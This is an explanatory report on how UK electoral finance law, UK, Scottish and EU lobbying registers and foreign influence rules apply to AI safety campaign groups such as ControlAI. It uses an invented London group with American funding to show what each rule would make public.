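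Lord Hodgson, a Conservative peer, examined the rules after the 2015 election for the UK Government's *Third Party Campaigning Review*. He recommended replacing the reasonable-person test with one based on the campaigner's actual intention, and cutting the regulated period from a year to four months. The government enacted neither change. A test of actual intention would reassure honest campaigners, but it would be harder to enforce because the regulator would have to prove what a group intended.

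Defenders of the Act reply that it covers only a small part of campaigning. When the Commission published its first guidance, its chief executive, Peter Wardle, called non-party campaigners "vital to a healthy democracy" (Civil Society, *Electoral Commission publishes Lobbying Act guidance for charities*). According to later guidance, campaigning by charities that follow charity law will in most circumstances not meet the purpose test (Withers, *Electoral Commission publishes new guidance for non party campaigners*). Limits on parties would also mean little if a wealthy supporter could spend freely through a separate group. Election observers from the OSCE, a security organisation with 57 member states, had recommended that Britain regulate third-party campaigning.

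The reply is convincing for most of what AI safety groups do. Briefing MPs, marching past company offices and campaigning steadily for a ban all stay outside the rules unless the group uses them to appeal to voters. The objection is stronger for scorecards and lists of supporters, where changing a heading or date can affect whether the rules apply. The code's statutory defence has reduced the risk since 2023, but to rely on it, a group has to study the code and record its reasoning.

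### The Representation of the People Bill

The government plans to change the rules on political donations through the Representation of the People Bill, which it introduced in the House of Commons in February 2026. The bill went to the House of Lords on 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). On 26 November, the Lords were still considering it in committee and were due to debate its political finance provisions over the following weeks, and the government had just tabled another 180 amendments (Picton and Hawley, *Loose ends*, 2026). The bill is not yet law, and its details could still change.

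The bill would introduce "Know Your Donor" checks. According to the UK Government's *Political finance* (2026), anyone who receives a regulated donation of more than £11,180 would have to assess the risk that the money came from a foreign or illicit source, then decide whether to keep it. Spotlight on Corruption's *New Representation of the People Bill* notes that the duty would apply to campaigners as well as parties and candidates. At present, campaigners have to establish only that the donor is permissible, not where the donor got the money.

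A company can currently be a permissible donor if it is incorporated and carries on business in the UK, even if foreigners own it and it earns almost nothing. The bill would require a UK headquarters and, broadly, majority ownership or control by UK electors or by British citizens who usually live in the UK. A British subsidiary of an American technology company can now pay for a non-party campaigner's election adverts, but it would usually fail the new ownership test.

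The bill originally required a donor company to have enough revenue to cover its gift. Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, argued for a test based on profit in his independent review of foreign money in British politics, *The Rycroft Review* (2026), because a company can have large revenues and make little or no profit. In its July 2026 response, also titled *The Rycroft Review* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2026), the government agreed to use profits after tax, measured over five years. It also promised to define profit in a way that suits companies not set up to make one, which matters to non-profits that want to fund each other's campaigns.

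Rycroft's fifth recommendation was to make donor checks more like the money-laundering checks that banks and law firms carry out. He wanted the law to require extra checks for very large gifts and for donors in certain places. The government accepted the recommendation but did not go as far. It is adding the donor's location to the bill as a risk factor and leaving very large gifts mainly to guidance.

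The government is also capping donations from British voters living abroad at £100,000 a year, and the cap will apply to gifts made since 25 March 2026. Suppose the individual who gives the London group £150,000 lives in California, is on the UK electoral register and earmarks the whole sum for election adverts. The group could accept the money now, but would have to return the excess once the cap became law.

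Rycroft's fourth recommendation would affect non-party campaigners much more. Under the present rules, a campaigner that spends less than £10,000 in the regulated period does not have to register, so it can take money for election campaigning from anyone. Rycroft called this a "significant loophole". Ten unconnected groups could each spend £9,000 of foreign money on adverts without any donor checks, although the joint campaigning rules would apply if they were following a common plan.

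He also thought the regulated period had become outdated because campaigning now goes on all year. The year-round activities that concerned him included pressing governments to adopt policies and "pushing issues up the political agenda". He recommended that all money for campaign spending should come from permissible donors throughout the electoral cycle, and that campaigners above the reporting thresholds should publish an annual account of this spending and the donations behind it. He also recommended that the government widen the definition of campaign spending.

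That describes almost everything the London group does. If the new definition covered its adverts for a ban at all times, the American foundation's £600,000 could probably no longer pay for them. Much would depend on the drafting, because a rule about donations given for campaign spending might not cover general grants, but a rule that the spending itself must come from permissible donors would. Rycroft accepted that wider rules would bring many organisations into the system and said the burden on small and volunteer-led groups had to be proportionate.

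The government accepted this recommendation in principle, but the bill covers only the part about candidates. The government has committed to consultation and further work before changing the rules for non-party campaigners, saying that new rules should not unduly limit campaign groups in "civic advocacy". It has separately ordered a review of campaign spending, according to Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities*. The consultation may therefore matter more than the bill to a British AI safety group with an American funder.

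## UK lobbying registers and what they leave out

A private meeting with an MP does not count as election spending, and lobbying registers usually don't record it either. Britain has a register of consultant lobbyists, a Scottish register that also covers in-house staff, and a scheme for people who act on the instructions of foreign governments. ControlAI has published enough about its work in Parliament to show what each would cover.

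### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

The most detailed figures are in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community. The writers disclose a conflict of interest: some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, the two groups collaborate, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft. The writers also recommend giving ControlAI more money, and much of their data comes from its impact report and staff. Outsiders can check a signature by asking the politician, but they cannot verify the number of meetings.

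ControlAI started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, and about three of its staff worked on the campaign. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and had briefed the prime minister's office. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5% later signed. The statement asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, not a ban, so an MP who signed it would not necessarily vote for the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

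On 18 March 2026, MPs tabled an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. It would let a minister shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

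### The Register of Consultant Lobbyists

Part 1 of the 2014 Lobbying Act makes it an offence to carry on the business of consultant lobbying without registering first. *Guidance from the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists* (2025) sets out three tests, and a lobbyist has to register only if it meets all of them. The first is that it communicates personally with a minister, a permanent secretary or the holder of an equivalent post about government business. The second is that it does so in the course of a business, for payment and on behalf of a client. The third is that it is registered for VAT, the UK sales tax. VAT registration is compulsory for businesses with a taxable turnover above £90,000 a year.

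Government business includes legislation, policy, contracts, grants and any other function of government. A text message, a chance conversation at a party conference or a social media post directed to a minister's account can count. The equivalent posts include the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, whom an AI campaigner might well approach. Messages to special advisers (ministers' political appointees) and private secretaries do not count, although a letter addressed to the minister and sent through the private office does. The scheme does not cover contact with MPs and peers who are not ministers.

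Whether a consultant has to declare a client depends largely on whether the minister can see that the consultant is involved. A consultant who arranges a meeting directly with a minister has to declare the client, even if the consultant does not attend. But if the consultant writes a letter and the client sends it without any sign of the consultant's involvement, neither has to declare anything.

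Registered lobbyists file a return within two weeks of the end of each quarter, according to the UK government's *Questions on the requirement to Join the Register*. The return names the clients they lobbied for or were paid to lobby for. It does not have to name the minister or describe the subject, so a reader can learn that an AI company hired a consultancy that quarter but not what the company wanted. The registrar can fine a lobbyist up to £7,500 for breaking the rules.

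The register is this narrow by design. In a consultation paper, the UK government (2014) explained that the register would complement the lists of ministers' and permanent secretaries' meetings that departments publish every quarter. The public can see whose interests were represented when a list shows a meeting with Microsoft, but needs another source to identify the client when it shows a meeting with a consultancy.

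ControlAI's briefings fall outside the register for two separate reasons. Its staff lobby for their own employer rather than a client, and most of the people they brief are backbench MPs and peers. Its non-profit status makes no difference, because the Act has no general exemption for non-profits or charities.

The invented London group, with its £600,000 from an American foundation, needs to look more closely at the payment test, because payment can be indirect and can cover work that is only partly lobbying. A grant to support the group's own campaign still does not make the foundation a client. The foundation would look much more like one if it paid the group to put the foundation's own proposals to the technology secretary. Even then, the group might not have to register under the VAT test, because donations and ordinary grants are not normally taxable turnover.

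The group would appear in the register if it hired a VAT-registered consultancy to write to ministers. Baroness Hayter, a Labour peer, objected in a debate that a small pressure group that needs outside help appears on the register, while a large technology company can send its own public affairs staff to see a minister and stay off it (Hansard, *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill*, 2026).

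### The Scottish register

The Lobbying (Scotland) Act 2016, in operation since March 2018, covers in-house staff as well as consultants. It applies to contact with ordinary members of the Scottish Parliament (MSPs) as well as Scottish ministers, their special advisers and the Scottish Government's permanent secretary. It has no VAT test. The Scottish register has about 1,500 entries, according to Hayter, compared with just under 300 in the UK register.

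Scotland instead limits its scheme by the form of contact. It covers only face-to-face conversations, including video calls, and leaves out emails, letters and ordinary telephone calls. The person lobbying must also be paid, so a PauseAI volunteer who visited an MSP would have nothing to register.

An organisation has 30 days to register after its first regulated conversation, and then files a return every six months. Registration is free. Each entry gives the politician's name, the date and place of the conversation, who did the lobbying and what they hoped to achieve, which is far more than the UK register requires. An organisation that fails to register or gives false information can be fined up to £5,000.

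The Act exempts from registration an organisation's conversations with an MSP for the area where it operates, its replies to an MSP who has asked for its views, and its evidence to a parliamentary committee. It also exempts lobbying by an organisation with fewer than ten full-time-equivalent employees, unless the organisation lobbies for someone else or exists mainly to represent other people's interests.

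The small-organisation exemption could have applied to ControlAI for part of its campaign. lgonza puts its full-time staff at between 9 and 15 during 2025 and early 2026. ControlAI could probably have briefed MSPs without registering while it had nine employees, but it would have lost the exemption on hiring a tenth. After that, its answers to MSPs' requests for information would still have been exempt, but not briefings it had sought itself.

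The 32 devolved signatories do not show how many Scottish entries there should be, because the published figures do not divide them between Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and some politicians signed by email without a meeting. Wales and Northern Ireland have no equivalent statutory register, so a briefing in Cardiff or Belfast would go unrecorded even if the same briefing in Edinburgh had to be registered.

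### Foreign governments and the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme

Since 1 July 2025 the UK has also had the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, created by the National Security Act 2023. It is separate from the consultant lobbyists' register, and a person can have duties under both. Whether the scheme applies depends on who directs an activity, so it can apply to an unpaid volunteer or a non-profit as readily as to a professional lobbyist.

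The scheme's political influence tier covers arrangements in which any foreign power directs someone to try to influence British politics. A foreign power can be a government, a government agency, a regional or local authority abroad, or a foreign governing party. The activity can be contacting ministers, MPs, peers, members of the devolved legislatures, election candidates or senior officials. It can also be running a public campaign that does not make the foreign power's role clear, or distributing money for a political purpose. Whoever makes the arrangement has 28 days to register it.

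The enhanced tier applies to foreign powers, and bodies they control, that the government has named as a particular risk, starting with Russia and Iran. Almost any activity in the UK at their direction, political or not, must be registered before it starts. A technical study of AI chips for a Russian ministry could need registering even if nobody showed it to an MP. The maximum prison sentence is five years for offences under the enhanced tier and two years under the political influence tier.

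Direction means an order or instruction. A polite request can count as direction if the foreign power has some hold over the person, such as a contract or the promise of payment. Neither funding alone nor agreement with a foreign government's policy counts as direction.

A private American foundation is not a foreign power, so its £600,000 grant to the London group does not trigger the scheme. This is true even if the foundation uses the grant agreement to direct political work in Britain, for example by requiring the group to brief 100 MPs.

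The London group would, however, have to register the arrangement if a foreign government's AI agency paid it £50,000 to persuade MPs to support a treaty on superintelligence, even though the group already wanted such a treaty. If the agency gave the same sum for the group's general work, without instructions, the group would have nothing to register. If a government instead directed the foundation to arrange lobbying in Britain, the foundation would have to register, and the London group would need to find out whose instructions it was carrying out.

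### All-party groups and outside support for MPs

Parliament's own rules fill some of the gaps by requiring MPs and parliamentary groups to declare certain help they receive. These rules do not apply to lobbyists.

All-party parliamentary groups are informal groups of MPs and peers from different parties who share an interest. They have no official powers, but they hold meetings and publish reports. An outside organisation often acts as the secretariat and does the administrative work. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, has built much of its parliamentary campaign this way. After 40 years, it counts more than 375 parliamentarians in the groups it works with, according to lgonza.

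A group must register any benefit worth more than £1,500 from one source in a calendar year, including the value of secretariat work. If it receives more than £12,500 in a year, it must also publish a statement of its income and spending. A foreign government may not provide or pay for its secretariat.

Suppose the London group spent £20,000 of staff time running an all-party group on superintelligence. The parliamentary register would name the London group and give the value of its help. It would not normally name the American foundation that paid most of the London group's costs, because the foundation's grant was for general purposes.

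Individual MPs must register financial support and help in kind for their parliamentary work if it is worth more than £1,500 from one source. If a campaign group lent an MP a researcher for three months, the MP would have to register it. Under electoral law, an MP may take donations of more than £500 for political activities only from permissible donors, which excludes the American foundation. However, a foreign body may pay the reasonable costs of a trip abroad. The MP must register the trip if it costs more than £300, so an MP who accepted flights and a hotel for a conference in Brussels would probably have to declare them.

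Advice on the wording of an amendment is harder to classify. MPs routinely take suggested text from charities, companies and trade unions, and do not usually treat it as a gift. The official record of NC12 lists the MPs who signed it. ControlAI's part in the drafting is known because ControlAI and its supporters publicised it.

### Where each contact leaves a record

The following table applies these rules to the main kinds of contact in a campaign like ControlAI's, assuming that no foreign government directs it.

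| Contact | Public record |
|---|---|
| Staff brief a backbench MP or a peer | None |
| Staff meet a UK minister | The department's list of ministers' meetings |
| Staff brief a special adviser or most officials in the prime minister's office | None |
| Staff meet an MSP in person or by video | Scottish register, unless an exemption applies |
| Staff email or telephone an MSP | None |
| Staff meet a member of the Welsh or Northern Irish legislature who is not a minister | None |
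| Staff help an MP to draft an amendment | The amendment itself, which names only the MPs |
| Supporters email their MPs through an online tool | None |
| A VAT-registered consultancy writes to a UK minister for the campaign | UK register, which names the campaign as a client |

Official lobbying records therefore omit almost everything ControlAI reports doing at Westminster. They also omit its supporters' emails, of which British subscribers to its mailing list sent more than 10,000, according to lgonza. ControlAI did not evade the rules, since none required it to register. It has disclosed more about its parliamentary work than the law requires, but it chose what to disclose and can stop at any time.

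### The AI industry's meetings with ministers

AI companies lobby ministers much more than ControlAI does, so official records contain more about them. lgonza and a co-writer searched departments' lists of ministerial meetings and the consultant lobbyists' register for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025. They counted 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or organisations favourable to it, and about one with ControlAI.

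Of the 530 meetings, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry organisations together had 28. The search also found 12 AI organisations that used consultant lobbyists. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each used three lobbying firms, and Google used two.

The comparison with ControlAI is uneven, as the writers acknowledge. Companies concentrate on ministers, whereas ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, and nobody publishes a list of MPs' meetings that could be used to count the industry's contact with them. The figure of 530 is also a minimum, because it leaves out special advisers and informal conversations. A meeting is not evidence of improper influence, since ministers are supposed to hear from the industries they regulate.

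The count also depends on judgments about which meetings were about AI, often made from a few words in a spreadsheet, and which organisations were favourable to the industry. For the science department, the reported ratio of 8.7 industry voices to every non-industry voice implies about 244 industry meetings, given 28 non-industry meetings, but the reported count is 314. The ratio may use a narrower definition of industry. On either figure, industry had far more access to the department than its critics did.

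### Proposals to widen the register

Campaigners for reform often say that the UK register covers only about 4% or 5% of lobbying, based on figures that measure three different things. Spotlight on Corruption, an anti-corruption group, says consultants make up 4% of all lobbyists. The Ethics and Integrity Commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* puts consultants' share of lobbying activity at 4% to 6%. The Labour MP Phil Brickell cites Transparency International UK's *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government* (2026) for the finding that no more than 4% of the organisations in ministers' meeting records appear on the register. This last figure is the easiest to check, because the records and the register are both public.

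A lobbying firm based abroad may have no UK VAT registration, in which case it can lobby ministers for a paying client without joining the register. Rycroft's review of foreign money in politics recommended removing this VAT exemption for all foreign-based bodies that would otherwise have to register (recommendation 15). The change could cover a private American consultancy with no UK VAT number. It would not cover the Future of Life Institute as long as the Institute's own staff lobbied for its own cause, because the other tests for registration would still apply.

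Rycroft also recommended that ministers consider widening a lobbying review already under way to examine how foreign money could reach think tanks and other parts of political life. This sixteenth recommendation is closer to the London group's situation, since the group takes foreign money and tries to change British policy without funding a party.

In its July reply to Rycroft, the government accepted that the VAT rule had unintentionally exempted foreign-based lobbying. It said the Cabinet Office was considering reforms to the rule, but did not commit to a particular change. It declined to widen the lobbying review because there was not enough time, although it agreed that foreign funding of think tanks and lobbying deserved careful consideration.

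The Ethics and Integrity Commission, which promotes standards in public life, carried out that review. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked for it on 11 March 2026, amid a scandal over Peter Mandelson, his former ambassador to Washington. The Commission reported on 9 July. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026), the Commission recommended requiring all lobbyists, including in-house staff, to register. It also recommended abolishing the VAT condition and the exemption for organisations whose lobbying is incidental to their other work.

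The new register would also cover contact with special advisers, directors general, directors and advisers of similar rank, according to Allott (2026) in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*. The government would refuse requests for lobbying meetings from unregistered organisations. The Commission suggested raising the maximum fine from £7,500 to £75,000, subject to consultation.

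ControlAI would have to register under these proposals to lobby a minister, and the rules would also cover contact with special advisers in the prime minister's office. Lobbyists would have to state on a single website how their organisations are funded and what they are lobbying about. The website would also include the government's own records of meetings. These disclosures could make the American foundation's support for the London group public for the first time, depending on how much detail the law required. But the proposals do not cover lobbying of ordinary MPs and peers, so most of ControlAI's 160 meetings would remain outside the register. Spotlight on Corruption wants Parliament to consider that lobbying separately.

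Hayter's private member's bill, which the Lords debated six days before the Commission reported, would also bring in-house lobbyists onto the register. The Conservative front bench supported openness in principle but not the bill as drafted. Its spokesperson warned that the existing fee of £1,000 a year could discourage small businesses and charities from approaching ministers. That fee would be 0.1% of the London group's budget and about 1% of PauseAI UK's. The Commission proposed charging smaller organisations less.

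None of this is law yet, and earlier proposals have made little progress. In July 2025 a minister said in a written answer (*Lobbying*, Cabinet Office, 2025) that the government would not respond in full to a Commons committee's report on the subject, because the committee had produced it under the previous government. The Commission's chair, Doug Chalmers, wrote on 22 October 2026 that momentum for reform had slowed. A month later, Brickell complained in *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?* that the government had still not responded to the Commission's report. The journalist Peter Geoghegan published the piece the day before the Commons was due to debate lobbying.

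## How the EU Transparency Register works

The invented London group could brief MPs for years without appearing in a lobbying register, but in Brussels it must register before its staff can hold a planned lobbying meeting with even a middle manager at the European Commission. Its public entry will show its whole budget and its two largest donors.

### The 2021 agreement

The register's rules come from the European Parliament, Council of the European Union and European Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), in force since 1 July 2021. No EU law requires lobbyists to join the register, although the agreement's full title includes the word "mandatory". The agreement binds only the three institutions that signed it. Each has committed to refusing certain kinds of access to unregistered interest representatives, a principle officials call conditionality.

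The institutions use this indirect method because the agreement's legal basis, Article 295 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, lets them make binding arrangements for working with each other. They can therefore tell their own officials whom to meet, but they cannot use such an arrangement to fine an outsider. A group that lobbies without registering does not break the agreement.

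The European Parliament and the Commission opened their first joint register in 2011, and the Council became a full partner in 2021. The institutions have since reserved more kinds of access for registered groups, partly in response to allegations in December 2022 that Qatar had bribed members of the Parliament. Membership has grown as a result. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), an analysis for the campaign group Transparency International EU, counted 4,112 organisations that joined in 2025 and a total of 17,269 in April 2026. The United States and the UK each have more registered organisations than most EU member states.

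### What each institution closes to unregistered groups

In *Transparency in European Public Affairs*, Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025) list the restrictions in force in November 2025. They presented the list for the register's joint Secretariat, and each is an official at one of the institutions.

| Institution | What only registered groups may do | What unregistered groups may still do |
|---|---|---|
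| European Commission | Meet commissioners, their private offices (called cabinets) and all managers down to head of unit; sit on expert groups as an organisation or as the representative of an interest | Meet staff below head of unit; answer public consultations |
| European Parliament | Hold access passes; speak at or co-organise hearings and events on the premises; take part in intergroups, where MEPs from different parties discuss a shared interest; meet managers in the administration | Meet MEPs and their assistants |
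| Council of the EU | Meet the secretary-general and directors-general; attend thematic briefings; speak at public events that its secretariat organises | Meet other staff, who should first consider whether the meeting is appropriate and consult their managers |

The biggest recent change is that more Commission staff must refuse unregistered visitors. Until the end of 2024, the rule covered only commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, who head the Commission's departments. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extended it from 1 January 2025 to all staff with management functions, from the secretary-general to heads of unit. By Kergueno's count, the rule now covers more than 1,400 officials. This matters to a campaign group because heads of unit and their teams do much of the detailed work on a proposal before a commissioner sees it.

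Managers must also publish the date, place and subject of each meeting within two weeks, along with the name of the organisation they met. They add minutes recording the main points and each side's positions. If the London group told a head of unit that the EU should ban superintelligence, anyone could read that in the minutes. The Commission does not name the individuals who attend for the organisation.

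The decision does not cover chance encounters or meetings at which a group answers a direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise. A Commission manager could therefore ask an unregistered research body to explain its tests of an AI model. The exception would be less likely to apply if the body also used the meeting to argue for stricter rules.

Parliament issues between 6,000 and 7,000 access passes a year. Its rule on events has applied since 12 July 2023. Agence Europe's *Active participation of lobbyists in internal European Parliament events* reports that the rule covers any event on the premises where a lobbyist is an active guest, even if a single MEP organises it. A conference in the Parliament like the one PauseAI UK arranged in February 2026 falls under this rule. Since 1 September 2025, Parliament's managers have been allowed to meet only registered groups, under a decision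 of the European Parliament (2025). The secretary-general can make an exception if registration would endanger someone's life or liberty, or for another compelling reason.

MEPs may meet anyone, though Parliament recommends that they meet only registered groups. They must publish scheduled meetings about parliamentary business whether or not the visitor has registered. A rapporteur, the MEP who leads Parliament's work on a file, must also attach to the report a list of the interest representatives who gave input. MEPs approved the current wording of that duty by 653 votes to 0, according to the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure concerning the declaration of input*.

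The Council of the European Union has the narrowest restrictions. Its *Council Decision on the regulation of contacts* (2021) applies only to the General Secretariat, the permanent staff who support the Council's meetings. The diplomats who negotiate laws in the Council work for the member states' permanent representations, and each government decides whom its diplomats may meet. All the member states have signed a political declaration on the subject, which the EU Transparency Register lists among the measures that make some access depend on registration.

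### Covered activities and exempt bodies

The agreement covers any activity meant to influence EU policy or decisions, including answering a consultation or drafting an amendment. Unlike the British register, the EU register has no payment test, VAT test or minimum size. Under its guidelines, a body with one person spending a tenth of their time on EU lobbying should still register.

If the London group built an online tool for Europeans to write to their MEPs, that would count as a grassroots initiative, even if all its staff were in London.

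Some activities are outside the agreement:

- what individuals do in a strictly personal capacity and not together with others;
- spontaneous, private or social meetings;
- replies to specific requests from an EU institution for information or expertise;
- legal advice on complying with existing law, and representing clients in legal proceedings;
- submissions that a body makes under a contract with one of the three institutions or an EU grant agreement;
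- formal talks at EU level between employers and trade unions.

The agreement does not cover a computer scientist who writes to her MEP about AI on her own initiative. If she and 20 other volunteers plan a series of letters and visits, their group is an interest representative, even if it pays nobody and has no legal form. Journalists and academics who follow EU policy without trying to change it have nothing to register.

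The register's rules exempt some bodies whatever they do: the public authorities of member states, intergovernmental organisations, political parties, churches, and foreign governments that act through their own officials and diplomats. Separate bodies that lobby for them are generally not exempt. The rules cover a party's affiliated foundation, a church's representative office in Brussels, and a consultancy hired by a foreign government. Charities, think tanks and other non-profits have no exemption.

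### A registration, heading by heading

The online form has 15 headings. According to the guidelines, filling it in takes 20 to 30 minutes if the applicant has the information ready. The Secretariat checks each application before publishing the entry and issuing a registration number.

The London group would give its name, legal form (company limited by guarantee), website and the addresses of its head office and Brussels office. It would also name the person legally responsible for it and the person in charge of its EU relations. Their email addresses stay private. The group would register both offices in a single entry, because an NGO with branches in several countries should register only once.

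**Aims and interests.** The group has 1,000 characters to describe its mission. It must then say whether it represents its own or its members' interests, the interests of clients, or no commercial interests. This choice determines what financial information it must give. A non-profit can still represent commercial interests, as an association of chip manufacturers does. The London group would choose the non-commercial option because it exists to advance a cause, not to make money for anyone.

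Under the "files followed" heading, applicants must name the EU laws, proposals or consultations they want to influence, with full titles if possible. A general topic such as "digital policy" is too vague. This is awkward for a group that wants a law nobody has proposed. It could list any consultation it planned to answer, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, if it wanted to amend that law. An applicant that has not started lobbying must describe the specific activities it is preparing. The heading also covers related campaigns, publications and events, and any intergroups the applicant takes part in.

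A registering group counts everyone who works on EU lobbying, including interns and volunteers, and records each person's time on it as 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a full-time job. Two full-time EU lobbyists in Brussels and a London director who spends a quarter of her time on EU work would count as 2.25 full-time equivalents. A volunteer group cannot enter zero just because it pays nobody.

**Affiliations.** The group lists the networks and coalitions it belongs to, its own member organisations, and other bodies it coordinates its lobbying with because they share a controller or sponsor. If its founders had paired the campaigning company with a research charity, the charity would probably belong here.

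The group must declare its total budget for the last financial year with closed accounts. This covers all its income and spending, not just the cost of its work in Brussels. It also ticks its main sources of funding from a list that includes EU funding, national public funding, grants, donations and members' contributions, and it names its large contributors. It lists any EU grants towards its running costs separately, with the amount and the source.

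The institutions' own systems add details to the entry, including the group's meetings with the Commission, its published answers to consultations and the names of staff with passes to Parliament. Old versions of the entry stay on the EU's data portal, so a group cannot erase a donor from the public record by updating its entry.

### When a group must name a donor

Under Annex II of the 2021 agreement, a non-commercial group must publish a contributor's name and the amount contributed if the contribution is more than both €10,000 and 10% of the group's total budget. The EU Transparency Register's *Documents* page shows that the Secretariat issued new registration forms on 3 July 2026, but a form cannot change the thresholds set by the agreement.

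The London group has a budget of £1 million, so 10% is £100,000. The American foundation gives £600,000, or 60% of the budget, and the individual gives £150,000, or 15%. Both sums are also far above €10,000, so the register would show each donor's name and amount. The £250,000 from small donors would appear only as a category, unless one of them gave more than £100,000.

Unlike under British electoral law, it makes no difference that the foundation gave its money for general purposes. It also doesn't matter that none of the money paid for the Brussels office. The group would do well to warn its large donors before it registers.

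For a group with a budget of €60,000, 10% is €6,000, but the group has to name a supporter only if the contribution is also above €10,000. If one supporter gave €9,000 and another gave €12,000, the group would have to name only the second. The first supplies 15% of the budget, the same share as the London group's individual donor, but stays anonymous because the gift is below €10,000. If that supporter gave another €3,000 in the same financial year, the group would have to add the gifts together and publish the name.

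The €10,000 floor determines whether a group with a budget below €100,000 must name a donor, and the 10% test determines this for larger groups. The rule therefore shows how much a group depends on a donor, not how much the donor gave. An organisation with a €20 million budget could take €1.9 million from one source without naming it. A group funded by ten donors who each gave exactly a tenth of its budget would not have to name any of them.

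A new organisation that has not yet closed its accounts for a full year must declare any EU grants, but it need not give its budget or other funding sources. It can use this status for at most 24 months. The London group has already completed a financial year, so it would have to name its donors from the start.

### What companies and consultancies declare

A company estimates what it spent on EU lobbying in its last financial year and picks a band, from under €10,000 to €10 million or more. The estimate should include staff, campaigns, events, consultants and a share of membership fees and office costs. In an example from the guidelines, a company with 25 employees, five of whom work on lobbying, counts €20,000 of its €100,000 office costs. A company does not have to publish its total budget or say where its money comes from.

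This makes the two kinds of entry hard to compare. A company that spent €80,000 on lobbying in Brussels would appear in the €50,000 to €99,999 band. If the London group spent the same amount, its entry would show its whole budget of £1 million and no separate figure for lobbying. A reader could roughly gauge its lobbying from its staff numbers, but its financial figure would be more than ten times that of a company doing the same amount of work.

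The bands hide differences between the companies that spend the most. *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026), by the German transparency group LobbyControl, gives the yearly lobbying spending that technology companies declared: about €9 million for Amazon, €8 million for Apple and at least €10 million for Meta. Meta is in the highest band, so its entry would look the same if it spent €30 million.

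Consultancies and law firms list each client they lobby for, the band for their income from that client and the EU files concerned. They may not write "confidential" in place of a client's name. A company or campaign group that hires a consultancy must also be on the register.

### The code of conduct and how the Secretariat enforces it

Every registrant accepts a code of 16 rules. Registrants must say who they are and whom they represent whenever they contact an EU institution, and they must keep their register entries accurate and complete. They may not use dishonesty, undue pressure, improper behaviour or offensive language to seek information or decisions, and they may not encourage officials to break the rules that apply to them. They may not misrepresent the effect of registration, so the London group could not tell donors that the EU had approved or accredited it.

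An ordinary letter-writing campaign is unlikely to breach the ban on undue pressure, since grassroots initiatives are a normal form of lobbying under the agreement. Threats or abuse from the group's staff could breach it.

Registrants must review and confirm their entry every 12 months. If they miss the deadline, the system suspends the entry, then removes it if they have not updated it within another two weeks. If the London group missed the email reminder, it could lose a meeting with a Commission manager. Registrants should report other changes within three months.

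Anyone can complain that a registrant has broken the code. Complainants must give their name, supply evidence and act within a year of the alleged breach. If the complaint is admissible, the Secretariat opens an investigation and gives the registrant 20 working days to answer. The Secretariat can then close the case, issue instructions or a formal warning, or remove the entry. It can also open an investigation on its own initiative and suspend an entry while it investigates.

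For a serious breach, the Secretariat can bar an organisation from registering again for between 20 working days and two years, and publish the decision. The organisation can ask the Management Board, made up of the secretaries-general of the three institutions, to review these measures. The organisation can then go to the EU's Court of Justice or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies.

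The procedure is lenient about inaccurate entries. Suppose the London group left the American foundation out of its entry and a journalist complained. The omission would break the code, but if the group added the foundation within 20 working days of hearing about the complaint, the Secretariat would have to close the case without a penalty and keep the group on the register.

The Secretariat makes thousands of routine checks a year, but it has shifted them towards new applicants. In 2024 it checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing entries, as Navarro and colleagues report. By mid-November 2025 it had made more than 6,000 checks on new applications that year but only about 1,800 on existing registrants, roughly a tenth of the register. An established organisation with an inaccurate entry therefore had a good chance of going a year without a check.

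### Criticism of the sanctions and the data

The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending and management, found in an April 2024 report on the register that the institutions had few ways to make lobbyists meet the registration and information requirements. In a press release reposted by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, the auditors contrast the register with national schemes that can penalise lobbyists. They also note that the Ombudsman had found maladministration because the Secretariat failed to carry out meaningful investigations.

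Daniel Freund (2026), a Green MEP, argues that without effective sanctions the quality of the data depends entirely on what registrants choose to disclose. Some entries support his criticism. Kergueno points out that the register lists Google as Irish and the Chinese car maker BYD as Dutch, because companies may give a subsidiary's address.

Defenders of the present system can argue that loss of access is itself a sanction, and a heavier one than it was at the time of the audit. The auditors criticised the institutions for applying conditionality only to top-ranking staff. A group that lost its registration could then still meet a Commission director or head of unit, but now it cannot. A two-year ban would seriously damage a group that relied on such meetings, but would do much less damage to one that mainly ran public campaigns and met MEPs.

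### MEPs and unregistered lobbyists

Kergueno calls MEPs' freedom to meet unregistered lobbyists a severe loophole. The London group could use it to make its case for a ban to all 720 MEPs without registering, as long as it met them outside the restricted events and did not need a pass. The MEPs would have to publish the meetings, but nobody could look up the group's budget and donors.

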